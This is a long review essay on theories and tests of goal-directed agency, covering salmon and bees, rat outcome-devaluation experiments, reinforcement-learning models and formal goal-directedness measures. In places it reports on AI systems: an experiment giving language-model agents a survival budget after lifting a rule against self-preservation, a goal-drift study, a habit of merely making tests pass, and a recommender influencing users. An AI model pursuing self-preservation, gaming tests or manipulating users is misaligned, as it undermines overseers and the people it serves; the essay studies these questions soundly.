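Some animals pursue goals that kill them. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. A worker honeybee normally has no offspring, and when she stings a mammal, she usually loses her sting and dies. Neither spawning nor stinging keeps the animal alive, so on a strict self-maintenance account neither behaviour has a goal. Natural selection explains both, because the salmon leaves offspring and the bee protects a queen whose offspring share many of the bee's genes.

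People are an even harder case for the self-maintenance account. A hunger striker may knowingly starve to death, and even the trip to Lisbon doesn't help keep the traveller alive.

Defenders can enlarge the system that maintains itself and say that the bee's sting maintains the colony. But the bee then looks like part of an agent, as a white blood cell is part of a body, and we have to decide again where the agent's boundary lies. Defenders can also let things other than bodies count as maintaining themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues include patterns of brain activity and social habits among the possible processes. A hunger striker might then be maintaining a political identity while harming the body. This lets the account cover human goals, but makes it harder to exclude things that aren't agents. A rumour also keeps itself going by getting people to repeat it, so these defenders have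 to explain why it is not an agent.

The selection account has trouble with things that lack the right history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of him. The copy would walk around a wall to reach food, but nothing selected its heart or its habits, so on Millikan's account they have no functions. Millikan accepts this because she means her definition to pick out a real kind of thing, not to match what we would say about imaginary cases.

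A software version of this case is harder to dismiss. Suppose a random-number generator, by sheer luck, produced a file identical to a trained model's weights. The two models would fix the same bugs in the same way, but under the theory only the trained one would have goals, which is awkward for a theory meant to predict behaviour. A similar case occurs in nature when a new mutation makes a bacterium avoid a poison. The first cell with the mutation benefits at once, but under the theory avoiding the poison becomes a function only after it has helped the mutation spread.

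Training also raises the question of whose goals a trained system has. If developers reward a model for passing tests, the standard seems to be theirs, just as the 20-degree target is the owner's. But the example of sheepdogs suggests that a goal can begin with someone else and still become the system's own. Breeders selected for herding for their own benefit, yet a sheepdog will go to some trouble to herd, and we would normally say that it wants to. Someone who thinks goals come from self-maintenance will point out that the dog, unlike the model, is alive.

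Perhaps a worse problem is that an agent's history may not determine its goal. If every test used in training was sound, a habit of writing correct code and a habit of making tests pass would have earned the same score. The two habits produce different behavior only when the agent meets a faulty test, and we can't tell from the record of its training which one the developers' rewards selected. Philosophers have long had the same argument about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves, and whether evolution selected them to catch flies or to catch small dark things.

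The two accounts seem to answer different questions. A history of selection explains how a tendency got into a system, and self-maintenance explains what the system loses if it fails. Fulda likewise separates evolutionary function from intrinsic purpose. The answers usually agree for a bacterium swimming towards food, but they can differ for a salmon or a trained model. A theory that covers living and digital systems should therefore give both answers, instead of a single verdict on whether a system has "its own" goals.

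### Does anything exclude machines in principle?

The self-maintenance account can include machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary ties it to metabolism, but in the 2009 paper Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They leave open the possibility of self-maintaining networks without metabolism. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2026) still starts from living chemistry, tracing the most basic agent to a protocell, a very simple cell-like system, interacting with its surroundings to stay alive. Starting there does not limit agency to living things. On the 2009 view, a machine that produced and maintained itself in the right way would qualify as an agent.

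Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the stronger claim that agency is not computational at all. An algorithm applies rules to a problem that somebody has already defined. A chess program, for example, starts with a board, a list of legal moves and a definition of winning. An animal in a forest has no predefined problem, and an unlimited number of things are true of its surroundings. It has to pick out the few that matter before any rule can apply. Jaeger and colleagues call this ability *relevance realization*. They think all organisms have it, including bacteria, and that it arises from the way organisms produce themselves. In a talk on the same subject, Jaeger describes the process as "not amenable to algorithmic solutions".

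Functionalists, who hold that being a mind or an agent depends on how a thing's parts work together and not on what they are made of, can reply that a cell obeys the laws of chemistry. If a computer could simulate that chemistry closely enough, the simulated cell would pick out the same features of its surroundings as the real one, and an algorithm would have done what Jaeger and colleagues say no algorithm can do. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The disagreement is then about whether agency is more like digestion, which needs the actual chemicals, or like arithmetic, which a simulation really performs.

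If agency is like digestion, a machine needs a body that makes and repairs itself to be an agent. A robot could in principle have such a body while an algorithm controlled everything it did. So even if a program alone can't be an agent, it doesn't follow that agency is beyond computation. Amahury López-Díaz replies differently in a review of *Naturalizing relevance realization*. He writes that its argument relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information, some of which might solve the problem of relevance.

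Defining a problem is also not obviously unique to organisms. Given a complaint that "the page looks wrong", a language-model agent can decide which files matter and write a test for the fault. The agent may have learned what matters from text written by people, who have bodies to maintain, but where the ability came from doesn't determine whether an algorithm can have it.

### Four thresholds and ways to measure them

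In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson try to make the self-maintenance account testable. They also allow for non-living agents, and separate four properties that other researchers often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system produces and maintains the constraints it needs in order to continue. This is self-maintenance, not independence.
- *Goal-directedness*: the system tends towards states that keep it viable. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, since it excludes goals that a designer sets.
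- *Agency*: the system uses its own internal organisation to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness*: the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

This requirement is stricter than the 2009 conditions. A cell that only corrected disturbances after they occurred would be goal-directed but not an agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six measures, and the simplest, the *semantic closure index*, asks whether a system makes its own interpreters. An interpreter is a part that turns a signal into a consequence, as a receptor does when it links a food molecule to the movement of flagella. The index is:

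SCI = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is how much interpreter *i* matters to the system's survival, aᵢ is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains the interpreter, and bᵢ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between signal and consequence. aᵢ and bᵢ are each 0 otherwise. Suppose a cell has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If it makes the first two and an experimenter supplies the third, its index is 8/10, or 0.8. An ordinary thermostat, which makes none of its parts, scores 0.

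Another measure, of anticipation, consists of two numbers. One is how much better we can predict the system's future viability when we include its internal variables. The other is how much its useful behaviour declines when we disrupt those variables without doing general damage. *E. coli* would be a good test because it turns down its respiration genes when it gets warm, before oxygen drops. If this is anticipation, breaking the link between temperature and these genes should make an otherwise healthy cell cope worse with the drop in oxygen.

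The remaining measures cover how well sensing and action predict each other, how often the system acquires new kinds of action, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns while staying viable. López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that no single measure is enough. A thermostat, for example, could score well on the first of these, because its reading predicts what the boiler will do and the boiler's activity predicts the next reading.

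The semantic closure index depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we counted the thermostat, its factory and its repair staff as one system, that system would make its own interpreters and the score would rise. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask researchers to declare the boundary in advance and repeat the analysis with others, which would at least show how much the score depends on that choice. So far they have given expected, not measured, profiles for systems such as slime moulds and nervous systems, so their proposal is more useful as a list of experiments than as evidence about which systems are agents.

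### Machines that set their own goals or pay their own way

One way to give a machine goals of its own is to have it generate them. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) ranks agents by whether they pursue a goal, switch between goals, generate goals or show what the paper calls *agent determinism*. At the highest level, agent determinism, the agent has laws of its own that help to determine what it does.

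Their model of such an agent has two levels. The lower level contains continuous quantities, such as the states of a neural network, and feedback adjusts them to reduce an error. The upper level contains a sequence of symbols that defines the error. For instance, the symbols might form the equation XY = YX, where X and Y are operations that the network performs. Feedback then adjusts the network until the order of the operations makes no difference. When the upper level rearranges the symbols, it creates a new equation and so a new goal. The symbols follow their own rule, so the laws of the lower level alone do not determine what the system does.

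Ohmura and colleagues argue that the model meets all three conditions of 2009, but it meets individuality only under their reinterpretation, which requires whatever initiates an action to lie inside the system but does not require the system to produce its own boundary. They concede that it is not yet clear how such a system would arrive at "meaningful" goals. This gap is serious because a thermostat with a chip that chose a new set point every hour would also generate its goals internally, but it would lose nothing by missing them.

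The opposite approach is to give a machine something to lose and let it work out what to do. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) did this with six language-model agents, which ran for about twelve weeks with internet access. Two agents used Claude models, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model that ran locally. Each call to a model cost money from a budget, and running out of money counted as death. The agents had no assigned task. They could write to people and to each other, publish their work and try to earn an income.

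The agents also shaped their own later behaviour. Like Ada, each relied on written files to keep its identity between sessions, and it could rewrite them, including the one that described how it should act. This is a little like a cell, which makes the parts that make its next parts, though the agents did not produce their models' weights or the computers they ran on.

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, but none earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, the first money any agent had earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and an internet built for human users, with phone checks and other barriers to signing up. They also observe that a language model that is good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at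 finding the problems it would need to solve to keep itself going.

Masumori and colleagues counted an agent's chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of such messages rose steeply from late April. But that was when the researchers removed an instruction that the agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. They also removed the agents' habit of staying silent when idle, and told them that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Removing that habit could by itself produce more spontaneous messages. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the new instructions from anything that emerged by itself, and they do not claim that the agents are autopoietic.

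The experiment therefore shows that people can build and observe software that has to pay its own running costs, but not that the budget gave the agents goals of their own. A better test would keep the instructions the same and vary only whether the money could really run out. If the agents saved money or looked for work only when it could run out, the budget would be guiding their behaviour. They still would not be precarious in the way a bacterium is, because an agent's files do not decay when its money runs out, and the researchers can restart it by adding more.

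## Testing for goal-directed action by experiment

The test proposed for the software agents' budget resembles experiments that psychologists have run on rats for almost a century. The psychologists change what an action leads to, or how much the rat wants the result, and see whether the action changes too.

### Thorndike's cats and Tolman's rats

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a string or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and bit at everything at first, but over many trials they escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that each escape strengthened a link between the box and whatever the cat had just done. On his view, the escape strengthens the link but is not part of what the cat learns (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*), so the cat pulls the string without expecting the door to open.

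Edward Tolman thought that animals did have expectations. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze of 15 T-junctions and counted how often they entered dead ends. The first group always found food at the end, and the second never did. The third found no food until the eleventh trial. On the twelfth, these rats entered about as few dead ends as the first group. They had apparently learned the layout without any reward and used what they had learned once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

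Latent learning suggests that rats have something like a world model, but it doesn't prove that they run in order to get the food. Blaisdell points out that the first meal might have strengthened the correct turns directly, in the way Thorndike described. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change how much the animal wants the food without changing what happens when it acts.

### Making the food unattractive

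The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues built such a test around two criteria. An action is goal-directed if the animal does it because it has learned that the action causes an outcome, and because it wants that outcome now. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call these a belief and a desire. The two criteria simplify the standard philosophical account of action so that we can test it in animals without language.

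Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained some hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and others to press for grain pellets, and gave each rat the other food free. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it, a step called *outcome devaluation*. This was the food that the experimental group had worked for and the food that the control group had received free. When the lever was returned, pressing it delivered nothing, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

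Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The last stage has to take place without food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could press, taste something disgusting and stop. One of Thorndike's cats could do the same, because a bad result would weaken the link between the box and the action. When no pellets arrive, the test can't teach the rat that pressing now leads to something nasty. The rat has to combine two facts it learned at different times, that pressing brings these pellets and that they are disgusting.

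In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the test more specific by training each rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When they devalued one of the foods, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and kept doing the other action. The rats must have learned which action produced which food.

An animal can also fail the test because it has not yet learned that it no longer wants the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats fell ill once after drinking sugar water. Only the rats that tasted it again before the test pressed the lever less. Rescorla, however, found an effect without this second tasting. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar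 water. After one illness, the rats did less of the action next to the reward but kept up the earlier one until they had tasted the sugar water again.

### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Devaluation changes the desire. *Contingency degradation* changes the belief by making the action useless while the food stays as attractive as ever.

Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment from 1998 in which each lever press had a 5 per cent chance of producing food. The experimenters then added free food, which had a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each second without a press. A rat that pressed once a second now got no more food than a rat that sat still. The rats pressed less when the free food was the same kind as the earned food than when it was different.

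The experiment needs to compare two foods because free food also keeps a rat busy eating, which leaves less time for pressing, and this effect is the same for both foods. But when the free food differs from the food earned by pressing, pressing still gives the rat some control over which food it gets, so it still has a reason to press.

### How an action becomes a habit

After enough practice, some rats keep pressing a lever for food that they would refuse to eat. Christopher Adams reported this in 1982, and several laboratories have replicated the result. According to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when the rat has long sessions with the lever.

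Such a press is a *habit*. As the rat learned to press, each pellet strengthened a link between the box and the press. The press fails the test because that link contains no information about pellets, so a new dislike of pellets does not change it. The press still has a function on the account that derives goals from a history of selection, but food no longer guides it. An action can therefore have the same history in two rats even though only one of them is pursuing a goal.

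The amount of practice matters less than the kind. In one study that Perez and Dickinson describe, some rats had a fixed chance of food on every press. Others had to wait for food to become available again, as nectar does in a flower. Even when each press was equally likely to produce food in both groups, only the rats with the fixed chance passed the devaluation test.

Perez and Dickinson think the rats noticed whether pressing faster brought more food. If *B* is the number of presses per minute and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pellet, the rat gets an average of 0.05*B* pellets per minute, which is 1 pellet for 20 presses and 2 for 40. If food instead becomes available about once a minute, a common formula for the number of pellets per minute is *B*/(*B* + 1). Then 20 presses bring 0.95 pellets and 40 bring 0.98, so pressing twice as fast brings almost no extra food. On their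 theory, practice produces habits partly because a practised rat presses at a steady rate and stops experiencing any connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets.

Bouton prefers an explanation based on attention. His group trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still passed the test. Only about half the tones in that experiment brought food. When every tone brought food, the rats formed a habit, perhaps because they no longer needed to pay attention to what they were doing. Bouton also reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual press goal-directed again.

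An animal can act out of habit in some ways while pursuing goals in others. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* found that, after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but licked and checked for food less. The test therefore classifies particular actions and does not show whether the whole animal is an agent.

### Why people rarely fail

The effect of practice has been much harder to find in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. The three-day group was less sensitive to the drop in that snack's value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, two of which copied Tricomi's method, and all five failed to produce the same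 effect.

In one of the five, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist. One group of 36 had 6 training trials, and another of 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The longer training did not make the students more likely to keep pressing the now pointless pedal.

These failures show that an effect found in rats may not carry over to people on the same schedule, even though nobody doubts that both can act for goals. They don't show that people have no habits, because ninety-nine trials in a laboratory are very few compared with ten years of reaching for the same light switch.

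Researchers can also find habits that don't exist, because they diagnose a habit when behaviour doesn't change after a reward is devalued. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. For example, someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still like another has a good reason to keep pressing the key for crisps.

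### Two programs and two levers

Reinforcement-learning researchers explain these results with two kinds of program. A *model-free* program stores a single number for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it. A *model-based* program stores what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth, and combines the two when it chooses.

Suppose the left lever gives grain worth 5 and the right lever gives sugar worth 4. The model-free program stores 5 for left and 4 for right. The model-based program stores which food each lever gives and what each food is worth. Both press left. Now grain becomes disgusting while the levers are out of reach, and its worth falls to −2. The model-based program calculates that left is worth −2 and right is worth 4, so it presses right first. The model-free program has no record that the left lever gives grain, so its value for left is still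 5 and it presses left first.

The model-free program eventually switches to the right lever. If it moves its value for the left lever a tenth of the way towards each new result, three presses without food lower that value from 5 to 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65, and the fourth press is on the right. If the presses delivered the disgusting grain, it would switch after only two. Because the program switches so soon, researchers concentrate on the earliest presses and compare them with those of a control group. If sugar had become disgusting instead, the model-free program would have made the same presses, but the model-based one would have started on the left.

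However, passing the test doesn't prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a program that learns which situations usually follow a given situation and multiplies these predictions by the current value of those situations. It learns the predictions by the same kind of error correction that a model-free program uses for reward, and it adjusts at once when grain loses its value. In its simplest form, it would do badly if the route changed instead. Suppose the left lever opens a door that used to lead to sugar. The experimenter puts the program in front of the open door, and it discovers that the door now leads to grain. A planner would work out that the left lever also leads to grain, but the simple version would still predict sugar.

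Equating habits with model-free learning is also open to doubt. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts tie the strength of a habit to repetition. If they are right, doing something often could make it habitual even if it brought little reward.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers only one chance to test each animal, just after the food loses its value. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that separates the two strategies repeatedly in the same person.

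*Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* describes a version with rockets. One rocket goes to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the blue planet 30 per cent of the time, and the other rocket does the opposite. On each planet the player chooses between two aliens, who may give the player money. Each alien's chance of giving money drifts over 201 trials, so the player has to keep learning.

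Suppose you take the rocket that usually goes to red, land on blue by chance, and get paid. A model-free player would take the same rocket again, because it was followed by money. A model-based player would switch, because the other rocket is more likely to go to blue. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies in people's choices. They also found both in a brain signal that researchers had thought was purely model-free, which suggests that the brain does not keep the two calculations strictly separate.

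Later work has weakened the conclusion that people mix the two strategies. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that the opposite can also happen, because a player who plans carefully with the wrong idea of how the task works can look partly model-free. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants fuller instructions, and the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. So we can interpret the results clearly only when we know what the player believes about the rockets, which will be hard to establish for a rat or a language model.

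### Thermostats and bacteria

The thermostat does surprisingly well on devaluation. If we turn the dial from 20 degrees to 5, it switches the boiler off at once, without having to learn that 20 degrees is no longer wanted. But if we disconnect the boiler from the radiators, the thermostat will keep switching the boiler on all winter, because it never learned that the boiler warms the room and cannot learn that it no longer does. It responds to its current set point but has nothing like the belief Dickinson describes.

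Testing *E. coli* poses a different problem. We could devalue a sugar by blocking the enzymes that digest it, but we couldn't then test the cell without the sugar, because the cell steers by the sugar itself. We could use a harmless substitute that fits the same receptor, but Adler's work suggests that the cell would still swim towards it, since his cells swam towards chemicals they could not use. Where metabolism guides the swimming, a cell might well stop swimming towards a sugar it cannot digest. It would then resemble a rat that stops pressing only after tasting the pellet, which the test without food is meant to rule out.

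Dickinson's criteria identify agents that learn what their actions cause. The cell may still have goals in some other sense, and a theory that includes bacteria needs a looser standard for such cells.

### Learning programs and language models

To test a reinforcement-learning program by devaluation, researchers change the reward for an outcome while the program is not acting, then look at its first choice. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* reports a similar test. The researchers trained simulated agents to leave by the left exit for between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, then switched the goal to the right exit. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps changed direction straight away, while agents trained for longer behaved more habitually. The match with rats is encouraging, but the designers built the agent to combine habits with goals, so it is weaker evidence than the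 same pattern in a system built for some other purpose.

*Latent learning* has received more attention. *Phasor Agents* (2026) tested a network of linked oscillators that explored without reward before rewards began. The network succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time with simulated dreaming sleep, compared with 6.5 per cent without sleep. When the researchers scrambled the timing of the oscillators, success fell to 3.9 per cent. This result is valuable because it links the behaviour to a particular internal structure.

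Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, tested language models for latent learning. Each model first trained on its own answers to problems, without anyone checking them, and then had ordinary training with rewards. One Llama model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 9.4 to 22.3 in the unrewarded phase. But after training with rewards it reached 41.3, compared with 40.6 for the same model trained with rewards throughout. Across six models, the final advantage from including the unrewarded phase ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points.

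The comparison with Tolman's rats is loose, because the rats were learning a maze they had never seen, whereas the models were becoming more likely to give answers they already tended to give. Making a model's most common answers more common can raise its score without teaching it anything new about the problems. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the answers the model has become more likely to give tend to be the better ones.

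*Latent learning* (2025) uses a sharper test. A model trained on the fact that Plato taught Aristotle can usually answer whom Plato taught. It can also answer who taught Aristotle if the sentence is in front of it. Answering that reversed question from training alone is harder, because the model may not be able to use the information for a purpose other than the one it was trained on. To address this, the paper proposes letting the model retrieve the original sentence.

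Something like the effect of practice may also occur within a single long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had language-model agents work for a while on a goal that was only a means to another, then return to their main goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the goals they stated at the end differed from the main one. This resembles a habit that outlasts its purpose, but the agents mostly described a blend of the two goals, which a rat that presses a lever for disgusting food presumably does not have.

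*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the two-step task for a language model, Llama, presenting it as text with fruit in place of planets. It examined the model's internal activity for signs of the prediction errors used in reinforcement learning.

### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies is an outcome-devaluation test of a language-model agent, and it isn't clear that anyone has run one. Developers could test the agent that fixes bugs by giving it two tools with meaningless names, K and M. In training, K produces a speed report, M produces a memory report, and each report earns the same reward. The developers then tell the agent, in a note that mentions neither tool, that speed reports now corrupt the customer's files. During the test, both tools reply only that the request has been received. If the agent first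 calls M, and a control agent warned about memory reports first calls K, then both agents have combined what they learned about the tools with the current value of each report.

Because of the reversal problem, the developers should run the experiment twice, once with the training history in the model's weights and once with it in the text the model reads. They should also ask the agent afterwards which tool produces which report, because an agent that can't answer may have failed from lack of knowledge rather than from habit. They could degrade the contingency by making speed reports arrive as often without a call to K as after one, then see whether the agent stops calling K.

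We can use the rat experiments to make predictions about software agents, though they weren't designed for that purpose. If the same principles apply, an agent trained with only one tool that always produces a reward should be more likely to form a habit than an agent that switches between two tools with different results. Making the tool produce a reward unpredictably, on half of the occasions when it is available, should also keep its use goal-directed. If experiments confirmed these predictions, the theory would pass the third check for a unified theory, which is to use findings about one kind of agent to correctly predict something new about another.

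### A shared pattern or a shared kind

If a rat and a language-model agent both passed, we would know that each chooses what to do by using what it has learned about its actions and what it currently wants. That similarity is real, and it supports predictions about what either will do when circumstances change. But we still wouldn't know how each makes the choice, since planning and stored predictions can produce the same first press. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. According to the paper, the two-step task requires a way to learn from feedback, a way to use the structure of the task, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the result. A match with human choices doesn't show that these parts are present, so we have to look for them.

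Damaging the inner part of a brain region called the dorsal striatum stops rats from adjusting to devaluation, while damaging the outer part keeps them sensitive to it even after long training. Researchers could run an equivalent test on a language model by finding the internal activity that represents the speed report, disrupting it, and checking whether the agent loses its sensitivity to devaluation but can still use its tools. If so, and if the agent also formed habits under the same conditions as rats, that would be fairly good evidence that rats and software share a kind of control. Passing the devaluation test alone is evidence of a shared pattern of behaviour.

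## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A devaluation test can show that one action depends on its outcome. Ranking agents also requires knowing which goal a system is pursuing and how strongly. Several groups, many of them with members at Google DeepMind, have tried to calculate this from behaviour.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that collects the most of a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that the inverse problem has no unique answer, because a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour.

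The simplest of these is a constant reward. If a rat receives *c* at every step whatever it does, its discounted total is:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total reward is 10 whether the rat presses the lever, sleeps or walks in circles, so every policy earns the maximum. Every policy also earns the maximum when *c* is zero, so a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

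Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This rules out the constant reward but leaves other, more sensible candidates. A rat that presses the left lever for grain may want grain, any food, or just to be on the left side of the box. An experimenter can tell these goals apart by moving the lever or changing the food. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that enough such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. But that result assumes the agent always maximises its reward and copes perfectly with new surroundings, which is not true of real rats.

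### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Dennett asked which stance predicts a system best. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned his question into a calculation. Their observer has two kinds of description to choose from. A *device* description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

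P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is its average probability under the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The device rules could respond only to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent descriptions. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of the device descriptions. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. It still counted as an agent, because the device rules predicted its route even less well. A triangle that set off for one balloon and then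 went to another counted as a device until the researchers allowed an agent's goal to change.

The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple and predict the same thing. One network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo picks a move without looking ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But describing its mechanism takes a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the method favours calling the network an agent.

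The result depends on which descriptions the observer includes. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, although neither kind of description predicted its movement well. A device rule with a memory for routes might also have explained the trip to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

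### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) objects that this method depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will stop the water as well as a plumber could. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have used something bigger, but the rock would have been the same. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

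They illustrate this with a mouse standing on ice between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right, so choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with a probability of 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, these probabilities swap. The mouse passes the test if it switches to the left after enough trials to discover the change.

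A further experiment can test whether the mouse's position is an end in itself or only a means of getting cheese. If it is only a means, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

If somebody replaces the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on whenever the room is cold. This makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy is fixed, but training in a different world would have produced a different one. They infer that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them,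 which fits the account that derives goals from a history of selection.

A language-model agent may do better than the thermostat here. Its weights are usually fixed too, but if it reads in a note that two tools have swapped functions, it can switch to the other tool without retraining.

The test can also reveal influence that designers did not intend. Tom Everitt and others had suggested rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers commonly build such models from records of past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would change, and so would the model and the system's policy. The system is therefore influencing people in a goal-directed way, by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

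The method has limitations. It counts a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. It also assumes that the system finds out about the change and responds in the best way, so a mouse that fails the test may only be a slow learner.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal.

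A goal by itself doesn't settle how good the system will be at reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they construct the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way, which means having the highest entropy. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system. For a single choice, the score is:

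MEG = max E[ log₂ π(d | s) − log₂(1/n) ]

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the option the system takes, *n* is the number of options, and π(d | s) is the probability the predicting policy gives *d*. E is the average over what the system really does, and "max" means we use the best predicting policy. When there are several choices, we add the terms.

Suppose a mouse has two paths and can tell which one leads to cheese. If it takes the cheese path 75 per cent of the time, the best predicting policy does the same, and the score is:

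0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 75 per cent | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent (chance) | 0 |
| Never | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the maximum score is 0.69 and a mouse that takes the cheese path 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

A mouse that never takes the cheese path is not choosing at random, which explains the odd-looking score in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but for simplicity they don't. As a result, a thermostat that controls a cooler scores as high as a working thermostat, because it drives the room away from the set point so reliably. Only a minus sign would distinguish the two.

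MEG gives every system a score of zero for a constant reward, because every policy is then equally good and the most random one picks actions purely by chance. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the score fell as the researchers made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying.

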